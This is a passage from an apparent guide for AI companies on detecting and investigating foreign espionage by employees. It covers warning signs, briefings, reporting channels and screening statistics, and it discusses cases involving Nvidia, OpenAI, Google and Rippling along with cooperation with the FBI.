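| Growing requests | Questions about unpublished work; a move to a private app | Searches and file access outside the employee's own project | Little, once the conversation leaves the platform | Questions sent from headquarters |
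| Direction | Unexplained money, travel or a second phone | Unusual copying, printing or uploads | Larger or disguised payments | Secret meetings and communications |

Company records are most useful in the last two stages, when the employee may already have passed on some information. Even then, the logs will not show an employee describing an experiment from memory. LinkedIn can trace one fake profile to hundreds of targets, but it does not know which of them have access to model weights. An agency can see a great deal if it is already watching the foreign officer, but very little otherwise.

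The first three stages look much like ordinary professional life. AI researchers constantly hear from recruiters, investors and foreign universities, and most of these approaches are genuine. Foreign governments also recruit openly. ASIS recounts the journalist Kim Zetter's report that an officer from the United Arab Emirates went through official Pentagon channels to meet staff leaving the Defense Digital Service, and offered to hire all of the roughly 30 people. None of those Zetter spoke to planned to accept. A company that treated every foreign offer as espionage would soon have more reports than it could read, so it should ask staff to look for concealment and for questions about confidential work.

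### Briefings and travel

A useful briefing describes real approaches to employees and explains whom to tell. Steptoe advises companies to train research, engineering, IT and business development staff regularly, including contractors and people outside the United States. Executives need the same training, and so do their assistants, who know the executives' schedules and may receive the first request for a meeting.

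Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all given staff advice about spies this year, according to IANS. It ranges from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Avoiding strangers is hard at events people attend to meet them. A more practical rule is to meet people freely, discuss only published work and report anyone who keeps asking for more.

Some companies have also discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. In California, that would invite claims of discrimination by sex and marital status. The companies would also still be sending married employees, who can be easier to blackmail over an affair. Sending people in pairs avoids the legal problem and gives each traveller a colleague who may notice something odd.

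Before a trip, the security team can lend the traveller a laptop that holds only the files needed for the trip. The traveller should keep it close, because hotel staff can open a room safe. The team should also provide a phone number that someone answers at night, and explain what to do if border officers demand a password. A ten-minute conversation afterwards is just as useful. The team can ask whether anyone already knew surprising things about the traveller, offered to pay them for a talk, or suggested meeting again in a third country. It should ask again a few weeks later, when follow-up messages tend to arrive.

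Briefings about travel to China or Russia alone would have been no help to the Google engineer, whose encounter was in New York.

### A confidential channel for reports

An employee who suspects an approach needs one person to call, and a feeling that something was off should be reason enough to call. The security team can ask the employee to save the messages, because fake profiles often disappear, and to stop replying until the team has looked into the contact. It should discourage employees from investigating on their own, because an engineer who keeps meeting a suspected spy to learn more may reveal sensitive information and could later look like a willing source.

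The team should then tell the employee what it concluded, even if that is only "we don't know", because people who hear nothing back tend not to report again.

Only a few people should be able to read the reports, and nobody should use them in performance reviews or decisions about visa sponsorship. But the company can't promise complete secrecy, because it may need to tell the FBI, and a court can order it to hand over its records. It also can't promise that prosecutors will ignore a crime. Employees should know this before they give details.

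Punishing employees who report honestly deters others from reporting, partly because it gives the foreign service a threat to use against them. An engineer might accept $500 from a client for a summary of public research, tell no one, and then be asked for the size of the company's training cluster. If the last person who admitted such a payment lost their job, the engineer has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the client can threaten to reveal the $500. That threat is much weaker if the last person had a calm conversation and kept their job. An employee on a temporary work visa has even more to lose, because someone who is dismissed typically has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

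The company can still discipline someone who deliberately handed over secrets. It should protect people from punishment for reporting and forgive small mistakes that they disclose themselves, even late. It also needs to watch for milder penalties. A manager who quietly takes an engineer who reported a contact off an interesting project "to be safe" will deter colleagues from reporting almost as much as a dismissal would.

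Reports about colleagues need to meet a higher standard than reports about one's own contacts. They need to describe conduct that an investigator can check, such as "He asked three of us for the same confidential file." A report that "He is always speaking Mandarin on the phone" does not meet that standard, and recording it would encourage more like it.

A rise or fall in the number of reports is hard to interpret. According to IANS, one member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which someone uses romance or sex to get close to a target, had nearly doubled in a year. Some of that rise may come from staff who have learned what to look for. Government contractors with classified work must report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. In the agency's latest count, their reports fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000, while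 incidents in which it found foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology rose from about 2,700 to 2,900.

### Outside work, gifts and new business contacts

Rules on outside work and gifts let a company see even harmless favours. Staff should ask before they accept any paid work in their field, including one-hour calls arranged by expert networks, which are firms that connect investors with specialists. These calls are a normal business, but a spy could easily imitate them because callers pay people to talk about their industry. The company should answer requests within a day or two, or staff will stop asking. Gifts, including free travel, need a simple threshold, say $100, with a lower one for anything from a foreign official.

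Disclosure rules will not stop someone who intends to spy, but they give an honest employee an easy way to refuse ("my company makes me declare this"). And if the company later finds an undeclared payment, the employee cannot say that nobody asked.

When an employee reports an offer from an unfamiliar consultancy, the security team can check some things the employee probably would not:

- whether the firm appears in a company register, and when it registered its website
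- whether its staff have a working history outside LinkedIn, or photographs that appear under other names
- who the client is, and whether the client confirms it on a number the team finds independently
- whether anyone else at the company has heard from the same people.

A genuine consultant may have good reasons to keep a client's name confidential, so refusing to give it does not prove that a foreign state is involved. But an employee with access to model weights should not work for a client nobody will name. Checking that a firm and its clients are real also won't detect an intelligence service using a real firm as cover.

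Companies need to check investors in a similar way. A fund considering an investment in an AI company may ask for technical details, and a researcher planning a start-up may discuss current work with a friendly investor. The company can ask a fund who owns it and where its money comes from, and withhold technical material until the fund answers. It has much less control over what its researchers tell investors on their own time, so the briefing should cover those conversations too.

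### Staff whose families are under threat

A state that uses coercion can skip the friendly stages. An engineer's father in Chengdu might call to say that local officials have visited him twice and want to know what she is working on. She has done nothing wrong, but she may fear that telling anyone will make things worse for him.

The company cannot protect her father, but it can pay for a lawyer who represents her and not the company, help her contact the FBI if she wants to, and give her time off. It can also agree with her to change her access temporarily. If she no longer has access to the files, she can truthfully tell the officials so, which may make her less useful to them. The company should put in writing that the change will not affect her pay or promotion, and set a date to review the change.

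The company should also keep her name out of any system that many people can read. If the foreign service has another source at the company, that source could find her name there and tell the officials that she reported them. For the same reason, the company should not contact her family or complain publicly without her agreement.

### Why screening everyone mostly finds innocent people

A company could search its records for signs of cultivation, such as unusual travel, emails from unknown consultancies or sudden interest in another team's files. This is difficult because very few employees are being cultivated at any one time.

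In this invented example, foreign services are cultivating four of a company's 4,000 staff. An automated screen catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, which is a generous assumption because little of the early contact touches company systems. Each alert takes an investigator ten hours to review. The second column shows what happens if the company learns from an outside tip, perhaps from the FBI, that a foreign service is cultivating one person in a particular team of 40.

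| | All 4,000 staff | Team of 40, after a tip |
|---|---|---|
| People being cultivated | 4 | 1 |
| Expected correct alerts | 3 | 0.75 |
| Expected false alerts | About 80 | About 0.8 |
| Share of alerts that are right | Under 4% | About half |
| Hours to review the alerts | About 830 | About 15 |
| Hours per correct alert | About 277 | About 20 |

One investigator would need about half a year to review the alerts for the whole company. The investigator would look into the lives of 80 innocent people and find three of the four employees who are being cultivated. More than 96% of the alerts would be wrong, so an alert can justify a discreet look at someone's work records but not an accusation.

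Catching more of the real cases barely raises the share of alerts that are right. Even if the screen found all four, that share would be under 5%. Cutting false alerts helps much more. If the screen wrongly flagged only 0.2% of innocent staff, it would raise about eight false alerts, and 27% of all alerts would be right. But that requires cutting the false-alert rate tenfold, when innocent people show the behaviour the screen looks for all the time.

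A second, independent test with the same error rates would also help, leaving about two correct alerts and between one and two false ones. But the tests are unlikely to be independent. A salesperson who travels constantly and hears from strangers every day could fail both for the same innocent reasons. Staff with relatives abroad could too, which would bring back the discrimination problems of screening by nationality.

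The tip helps because it raises the starting odds from one in 1,000 to one in 40. The screen still has a one-in-four chance of missing the person, so the company cannot conclude that a team with no alerts is safe. An investigator could review all 40 people's work records by hand in about 400 hours.

A report from an employee can narrow the search in the same way. If an engineer reports a message from a fake consultancy, the security team can search work email for the consultancy's domain and ask her colleagues whether they have heard from it too. The team might find six people to talk to, and most of them will probably be glad that someone asked.

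### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

The most prominent recent allegation of cultivation concerns Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive. On November 8, 2026, he acknowledged to his staff that he had had an extramarital affair, without naming the woman. News reports linked him to Alice Huang, an unrelated Chinese citizen and former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips until mid-2025. *What did Trump admin know about Nvidia spy claims?* (Cameron, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of more than $4.8 billion in purchases since June 2024.

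*Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized* (Mesa, 2026) describes New York Times reporting that US intelligence officials believe China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang. Surveillance reportedly showed her passing information to Beijing. The public cannot check either claim, because the evidence is classified and the accounts come from unnamed people. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told her to get close to Jensen Huang, or what information she allegedly passed on.

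China's Foreign Ministry has called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. His denial does not rule out that she worked for Chinese intelligence or took information without his knowledge.

Huang testified under oath to the House on December 1 that the two had been in "sporadic" communication from late 2023 until a few months ago, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). At least once, in China, she had unmonitored access to his smartphone and computer, which held sensitive company information. The committee's Republican majority wrote this summary, and the committee's chair, Brian Mast, is a critic of Huang. The summary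 does not say that she opened or copied anything. Nvidia might not be able to tell from its logs whether she did, because activity on an unlocked phone looks the same whoever is using it.

The problem Nvidia knew of with Megaspeed in 2025 was a possible breach of export controls. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, learned by email that year of a meeting between Jensen Huang, Alice Huang, a Megaspeed lawyer and two other senior Nvidia executives. They had discussed a Singaporean government investigation of Alice Huang, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter testified that he spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, then asked Commerce Department officials about their own inquiry. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. In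 October 2025, he ordered Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed.

Parts of the government reportedly knew more. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, received a classified memo based partly on surveillance of Alice Huang, according to Cameron's unnamed sources. Mesa describes reports that President Trump was told about the relationship in late 2025, though Trump says he learned of the allegations "not too long ago". Jensen Huang says he never received a defensive briefing, in which an agency warns someone that a foreign service may be targeting them. It is not publicly known whether an agency warned anyone else at Nvidia.

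In May 2026, while Jensen Huang was in Beijing, Alice Huang asked a group of Nvidia employees for a job in government affairs in China, according to the committee's summary of Teter's testimony. She did not get the job.

*Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Mast said he believed Teter had not known about the affair. Knowing about the relationship would have given a lawyer reason to ask whether someone was using the chief executive to influence how Nvidia handled Megaspeed, rather than seeing only a customer in trouble with regulators. When the committee asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said he "must consider the possibility".

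Several of O'Neill's warning signs seem to fit, including a secret relationship, access to senior colleagues and an interest in a sensitive business matter. But a company that spends billions on scarce chips has an obvious commercial reason to get close to the man who sells them, and people in an affair normally keep it secret. The known facts are consistent with an operation directed by Chinese intelligence, with ordinary ambition, or with a relationship that Chinese intelligence began to exploit only after it had started.

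Jensen Huang resigned in mid-November. Nvidia's chair then said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, but the board reinstated him days later (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The board voted on November 23, a day after Trump publicly called for his return. Trump said the attorney general had assured him that officials had no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law and saw no danger to national security in his return (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Those assurances concern Jensen Huang and do not settle whether Alice Huang was a spy.

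He remained chief executive on December 4, when two House committees released the transcript of his interview. The inquiries are continuing. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that senators have raised the possibility of subpoenas for board members.

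Ordinary briefings seem not to have reached Huang, who needed them most. He testified that he was unaware of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying and had no knowledge of the Ministry of State Security, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). A rule requiring executives to declare close relationships with customers might have helped, if he had followed it. A chief executive's declarations should go to a board member, because few employees will challenge the person who sets their pay.

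In his Senate statement, Huang promised stronger security training and said that Nvidia's chief security officer would report directly to him. The new reporting line should get warnings about other employees to him faster, but it is a poor arrangement for a warning about Huang himself unless the security chief can go to the board's new committee on national security and export controls without asking him first.

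## Investigating a suspected employee

An internal investigation usually starts with a single warning sign, such as a colleague's report or a download of 2,000 files on a Sunday. The company must then protect its secrets without destroying evidence or ruining an innocent employee's career. The order of the steps matters because locking the employee out immediately protects the secrets but can prompt a guilty employee to start deleting evidence.

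### The first day

A company lawyer should run the investigation with an investigator from the insider-risk team, a specialist who can copy data from computers without altering it, someone from human resources, and a senior manager who can approve cutting off access. The suspect's own manager should usually stay out of it, because people find it hard to act normally around someone they suspect. If the suspect works in security or runs the company, the lawyer needs a way to contact the board that the suspect cannot monitor.

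Putting a lawyer in charge also helps keep the investigation confidential. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company's conversations with its employees can be privileged if their purpose is to get legal advice for the company. An opponent in a lawsuit therefore usually can't demand the interview notes. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a company that gives its notes to the FBI will generally lose the privilege against everyone else too. The lawyer has to keep asking how investigators got each piece of evidence and stop any method that may be illegal, which Hewlett-Packard's lawyer failed to do.

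The team should save records first, because many systems delete them on a schedule. A camera system might overwrite its footage after 30 days. The team can turn off automatic deletion and copy the logs without the employee noticing. It should write down who handled each item and when, so that the company can later show that nobody altered the evidence. A manager who opens a suspicious file may change its dates and make it less useful in court. American courts expect a company to keep relevant records once it anticipates a lawsuit, including any that help the employee.

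In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, advised AI developers to list their proprietary data and who has access to it. With that list, investigators can quickly work out what a suspected employee could have taken, which might otherwise take up the first week of the investigation.

### Testing innocent explanations

The team should list every explanation it can think of and work out what else would be true under each one. Suppose the 2,000 files belong to a project the engineer left in the spring. If she was moving old work for a colleague, there is probably a message asking her to. If an AI coding agent was running under her account, the agent's own log should list the files. If someone stole her password, the login may come from an unfamiliar device. If she took the files for herself, the logs may show them going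 to a USB drive or a private account.

Investigators should also check her colleagues' records. If nine of the 12 people on her team made similar downloads that week, hers are very weak evidence of wrongdoing. Investigators who study only one person can make almost anyone look guilty, because most people have some late nights, foreign trips and cryptic messages.

The FBI made this mistake with Brian Kelley, the CIA officer it wrongly suspected of Hanssen's spying. Agents found a map of his jogging route in his home, with times marked on it, and thought it showed places for leaving secret packages. They then sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to warn him that he was about to be caught and offer to help him escape. Kelley reported the visit to the CIA the next day, as an innocent officer should. The FBI took his calm response as a sign of how good a spy he was, and he spent more than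 a year on leave before the FBI caught Hanssen.

A company can make this less likely by assigning one team member to argue that the employee is innocent. Before each test, the team should also agree on which result would clear the employee. If an innocent explanation holds up, the team should record why, restore any access it removed and close the case.

### Limiting access quietly

Before deciding what to do about the employee, the team can limit what the employee could steal. It might remove permission to copy model weights from everyone who has not used it in the past month, or require a second person to approve each transfer. Both are good practice anyway, and a change that affects 30 people is less likely to alarm the employee than one that affects only them.

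A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why this step should come early. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that an engineer is a thief, and that a thief would have a 5% chance each day of getting the weights out. If losing the weights would cost the company $500 million, each day of waiting costs an expected $2.5 million. If the engineer can reach only research notes worth $10 million, the expected daily cost falls to $50,000. Nobody will know the real probabilities, but the fiftyfold difference depends only on the value of what the engineer can still take.

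Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a thief can soon reuse stolen AI code, whereas someone who steals chip secrets still needs the resources to build the hardware.

### Watching, interviewing, suspending or referring

The team then has four main choices, and can use several of them in turn.

| Choice | Gain | Further loss | Warning to the suspect | Effect on evidence | Harm if the person is innocent |
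|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | May show intent and who else is involved | Continues, unless the company has limited access | Unlikely if few people know | Usually adds to it, if the monitoring is lawful | Investigators read their messages without their knowledge |
| Interview | An explanation or an admission | Likely to rise afterwards if access continues | Certain | The suspect learns what the company knows and may delete private copies | Stressful, but they get a chance to explain |
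| Suspend | Ends access to company systems | Falls, but copies already taken remain outside | Certain | Secures company devices, but ends the chance to see what the suspect does next | Colleagues notice and may assume guilt |
| Refer to the FBI | Access to powers the company lacks | May continue if agents want time | Unlikely at first | Agents can seek private records | A criminal inquiry can last for years |

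When a company monitors a suspected employee, it should set an end date and a clear question to answer, such as whether an engineer suspected of stealing files will open them again. Otherwise the monitoring can continue for months, and the company may learn a lot about the employee's life without learning anything about the suspected theft.

An early interview is often the best way to handle a minor oddity, because an innocent engineer may be able to explain it in ten minutes. If the evidence suggests serious theft or the involvement of a foreign state, the company should normally talk to the FBI before it interviews the suspect. Once the suspect knows about the investigation, agents may lose the chance to watch a meeting or find a phone before its messages are deleted.

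Two people should conduct the interview. If a lawyer takes part, they should explain at the start that they represent the company, not the employee. The interviewers should already know the answers to many of their questions. They can begin with open questions, such as "What were you working on that weekend?", and hold back the logs until the employee has given an account. In a serious case, a colleague should collect the employee's laptop and cut off their access as the interview starts. The interviewers should tell the employee to preserve any company files at home, and agree with them on how to return the files without destroying evidence.

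While the facts are unclear, suspending a suspected engineer on full pay is fairer than dismissing them, and it better protects someone on a work visa. The company should tell colleagues only that the engineer is on leave. It should also decide in advance who will meet the engineer on the first day back if the investigation finds nothing.

### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI employee Abdulrahman Alfozan was arrested nine days after the company found a hidden recorder. He has pleaded not guilty, and the law presumes him innocent. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the recorder on about September 30, 2026, in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about September 28.

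A security team found it in a routine sweep, according to *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026). When the article was published, OpenAI had not said whether Alfozan's earlier questions to its internal AI tool about meeting rooms had raised an alert. If they had not, the sweep started the investigation.

The company then had to connect the device to a person. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) that it used its own AI models to "understand the device and where it had ...". The device's contents did not help. OpenAI and the Justice Department describe them as encrypted, while the FBI affidavit says they "may have been", so it is unclear whether the recorder captured any conversation.

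Cameras outside the room gave OpenAI better evidence. Gioino, citing the affidavit, reported that they showed Alfozan near the room from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. on September 28, the day the recorder's software was compiled. Alfozan had no authority to use the room. But he could have been nearby for another reason, and this footage did not show anyone hiding a recorder.

OpenAI therefore put a camera in the room. At about 1:20 p.m. on October 5, it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, behavior that is much harder to explain innocently. The same day, security staff searched the bag he had left in a printer room and removed the second recording board.

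Taking the board stopped anyone from using it, but risked warning him. He collected the bag from lost property at around noon the next day, then wrote that someone had stolen a credit card, about $500 in cash and several other items from it. His list, which Gioino quotes, does not include a recording board. Prosecutors could present the omission as a sign that he knew what the board was for. The complaint about the cash shows why two people should search a bag together and photograph everything in it. Otherwise a suspect can accuse the investigators of theft, and they may struggle to disprove it.

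| Date in 2026 | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| September 30 | Found the recorder in a sweep | OpenAI |
| After September 30 | Copied its memory card and traced the device to an employee | OpenAI |
| After September 30 | Reported the discovery to the FBI | OpenAI |
| By October 5 | Put a camera in the room | OpenAI, while cooperating with the FBI |
| October 5 | Searched the bag and took the second board | OpenAI, while cooperating with the FBI |
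| October 9 | Arrested Alfozan | FBI |
| October 9 | Dismissed him | OpenAI |
| By late November | Found audio files on his personal computer | The government |

It is not publicly known whether the FBI asked for the camera or the bag search. The answer could matter in court, because different rules apply to evidence that a company gathers at the government's request.

Waiting appears to have helped OpenAI gather more evidence. If it had confronted Alfozan on September 30, it would have had only footage of him in a corridor and a memory card it could not read. Five days later, it also had film of him behind the television and a second device from his bag. The drawback was that he remained an employee for nine days after the discovery, though OpenAI may have restricted his access. The FBI also had a deadline, because he was booked on an October 12 one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, which has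 no extradition treaty with the United States.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Later filings suggest that it did not know the full extent of the problem. According to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Many of them covered what "may be trade secrets". A recorder installed on September 28 could not have made the recordings from earlier in the month, so if prosecutors are right, someone used another method that OpenAI had not noticed.

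*OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. OpenAI could look for the uploads in its network logs if he used a company device. It had no right to search his personal computer. None of these allegations establishes that he gave anything to another person.

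### The charge and the alleged Saudi link

Alfozan faces one count under the Wiretap Act. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he stole a trade secret or worked for Saudi Arabia. They may not need a recording from the conference room, because an attempt is enough. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

Officials have nonetheless presented the case as a matter of national security. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American technology from "foreign threats" when he announced the arrest. Prosecutors then told the court that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan allegedly replied in WhatsApp messages that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused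 of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026).

Those messages could fit a tasked operation, but they read more like a job negotiation. An engineer planning to join a Saudi company might collect his employer's secrets on his own initiative to make himself more valuable there. Or he might want the job and have nothing to do with the recorder.

Prosecutors also pointed out that his wife and baby son left the country the day after his arrest, on one-way tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for. The defence replied that the official was his wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of her visa, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on Wall Street Journal coverage. Prosecutors said the Saudi government had paid for the wife and son's original tickets. That would be stronger evidence of official support than a relative's help, but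 it would not show that anyone had asked for recordings.

Alfozan's lawyers say he planned to spend two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and then return. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview in November. His lawyers also say he bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation. But prosecutors date his questions about meeting rooms to about mid-August, so he may still have bought the tickets after the alleged planning began.

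On October 19, Judge Alex Tse ordered the engineer held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). When agreeing to release him on November 24, Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (first reported by the New York Times; AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). Tse was deciding on bail for the offence charged, so he did not rule out a link to Saudi Arabia. The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

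### Google and Linwei Ding

Google took a long time to discover that Linwei Ding was copying its files. Ding was a software engineer who worked on the systems that run AI models across large numbers of chips. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service, and he continued for about a year. Prosecutors later said he had taken more than 2,000 pages.

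Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. He later founded his own AI company in China and looked for investors there, while still working for Google. Google's security systems did not stop the uploads, and Google did not discover his outside roles or notice that a colleague was scanning his badge while he was abroad. Each fact might have looked minor by itself, but a badge in use in California while its owner's account was logging in from China would have justified a phone call.

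Google caught a smaller, later transfer. On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and a company investigator questioned him six days later. He said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted any company information in his possession, but he did not mention the earlier uploads.

Google responded quickly to that alert, but in hindsight the interview was a mistake. The investigator does not seem to have known about the year of earlier uploads, which Google's logs had recorded. Searching those logs before the interview would have shown that Ding's account was false. Asking a suspect to delete files also risks losing evidence of what they took. Prosecutors said Ding downloaded the stolen material to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, which means he did it after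 Google had questioned him. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

Information from outside Google's systems finally exposed him. On about December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of his start-up at an investor conference in Beijing the previous month. It then suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, which revealed the earlier uploads. Security camera footage revealed the badge arrangement. Google's security staff collected his devices, and on January 6, the day before his flight, the FBI searched his home with a warrant.

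Google took about 19 months to discover the main theft, but the FBI carried out its search little more than a week after the company learned of the conference. An earlier check of public Chinese business records might have helped more than another alert on file transfers. Even so, no affordable amount of monitoring would catch everything. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Axios that insider theft is hard to detect "short of having a camera that is always watching employees".

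Agents arrested Ding in March 2024. On January 29, 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, so the link to a state mattered here, though it does not under the Wiretap Act. The evidence included Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, in which he wrote about helping China match other countries' computing infrastructure. Prosecutors did not have to show that an intelligence officer had directed him. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10.

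Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but an investigation should still record how the company protected the files, because a trade secret loses its legal protection if its owner did not take reasonable steps to keep it secret.

### Testing a suspect with planted information

If ordinary records are inconclusive, a company can plant a piece of information and see who reacts to it. Rippling, an American payroll and personnel software company, says it did this in March 2025 to expose a spy working for its rival Deel. This was a commercial dispute with no foreign intelligence service involved, but an AI company could use the same kind of test.

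Rippling already suspected Keith O'Brien, a payroll compliance manager in its Dublin office. According to its lawsuit, he had been searching the company's Slack messages for the name of Deel, a competitor, an average of 23 times a day, though his job gave him little reason to. A reporter had also contacted Rippling with what appeared to be the contents of internal messages. Still, O'Brien might have made the searches because he was unusually interested in a competitor.

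Rippling's top lawyer then wrote to Deel's chairman, its head of US legal affairs and its outside lawyer. The letter mentioned a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and implied that former Deel employees had shared embarrassing information there. Rippling had created the channel for the test, and it contained no such information. Rippling says that within hours O'Brien searched for the channel and opened it.

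The test was persuasive because O'Brien had no apparent way to learn of the channel except through someone who had seen the letter. It did not show who had told him or why. Opening an ordinary decoy, such as a file called "next model weights" in a shared folder, is much weaker evidence because an employee might do so out of curiosity.

An Irish court then ordered O'Brien to hand over his phone to an independent lawyer. Rippling says he locked himself in a bathroom instead and left the building. In April 2025 he swore in an affidavit that Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, had recruited him and that he was paid about €5,000 a month to spy. He also said he had destroyed the phone. His account supports Rippling's, but he was in serious legal trouble when he gave it and had good reason to cooperate.

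Deel denied any legal wrongdoing. It said Rippling was trying to distract from accusations that Rippling had broken sanctions on Russia. In its own lawsuit, Deel accused a Rippling employee of posing as a customer to access Deel's product.

The Irish order shows that a company that cannot search someone's property itself can sometimes get help from a civil court. The American equivalent is narrower. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can order federal marshals to seize property without warning the suspect, but only in extraordinary circumstances and only to stop a trade secret from spreading.

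A company can also give different people different versions of the same information. Suppose 40 people know a model's release date. The company could divide them into eight groups of five and give each group a slightly different date. If one of the dates appeared in a newspaper, the company could start by investigating five people instead of 40. It would still have to check whether one of them had repeated the date to a colleague.

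This works for leaks to the press because the company can see which date was published. A foreign intelligence service would keep the date secret, so the company would learn which version had leaked only if an agency had a source inside that service and was willing to tell the company. Rippling avoided this problem by giving the bait to the suspected recipient and watching its own logs for a reaction, but it could do that only because it already thought it knew who the recipient was. An AI company that suspects a fake consultancy should speak to the FBI before trying the same thing, because agents may already be watching the people behind it.

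## Calling the FBI and working with it

An American company that suspects a spy on its staff can usually choose whether to tell the FBI. Federal law punishes people who actively hide someone else's serious crime, for example by destroying logs or lying to agents. Silence alone does not generally break that law, though several narrower rules may require a company to report.

### When a company must report

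Companies with classified contracts have the clearest duty to report. They must promptly send the nearest FBI field office a written report of any actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of their locations. A contractor whose computers hold certain unclassified military information must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

Most commercial AI work falls outside those rules. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a spy quietly copied the weights for a foreign government, the company would probably not have to report it under SB 53.

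A publicly traded company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. An insider's theft through the company's own systems can count as such an incident. The attorney general can delay the announcement if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and companies request a delay through the FBI. State laws require companies to notify customers whose personal data is stolen, but usually let companies delay the notice if the police ask.

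### Whom to call and what happens next

A company usually calls the nearest FBI field office first, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is in San Francisco. Each office has at least one private-sector coordinator, according to GovCon Wire's *FBI's Ryan Young Calls on US Companies to Stay Ahead*. The coordinator helps companies prepare for threats and can put them in touch with the agents who investigate foreign spies.

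The FBI also runs two membership networks for business. The Domestic Security Alliance Council had more than 600 member companies in 2022, according to the FBI, and InfraGard admits individuals after vetting them. Companies can use both to meet agents before anything goes wrong, but they should not discuss a suspected employee in either. In 2022 a hacker got into InfraGard by posing as a chief executive, then offered data on more than 80,000 members for sale.

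Companies benefit from knowing someone at the FBI field office before they need to call. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios in 2024 that regional FBI offices will brief AI developers on the insider threats they could face. He also said that some of the smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". Steptoe recommends writing down in advance who inside the company decides whether to call outside lawyers or the authorities. Otherwise, the security team may lose time during an incident looking for someone with the authority to decide.

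The company's lawyer should normally make the call. The lawyer can start by describing the problem without naming the engineer, to find out whether agents are interested. If they are, they will want a short chronology, a list of the records the company has saved, an explanation of why the missing files are valuable, and any travel plans the engineer has. They also need to know who at the company is aware of the suspicion.

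Agents then decide whether to open an inquiry, and may bring in a federal prosecutor. They will probably ask the company to keep quiet and may want more records, but they may never tell it what they find. In The Washington Times (2019), John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, said most of its Chinese espionage cases began with tips from the private sector. Those are the cases that reached court, so his remark doesn't show how often a tip leads to charges.

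### Calling early or late

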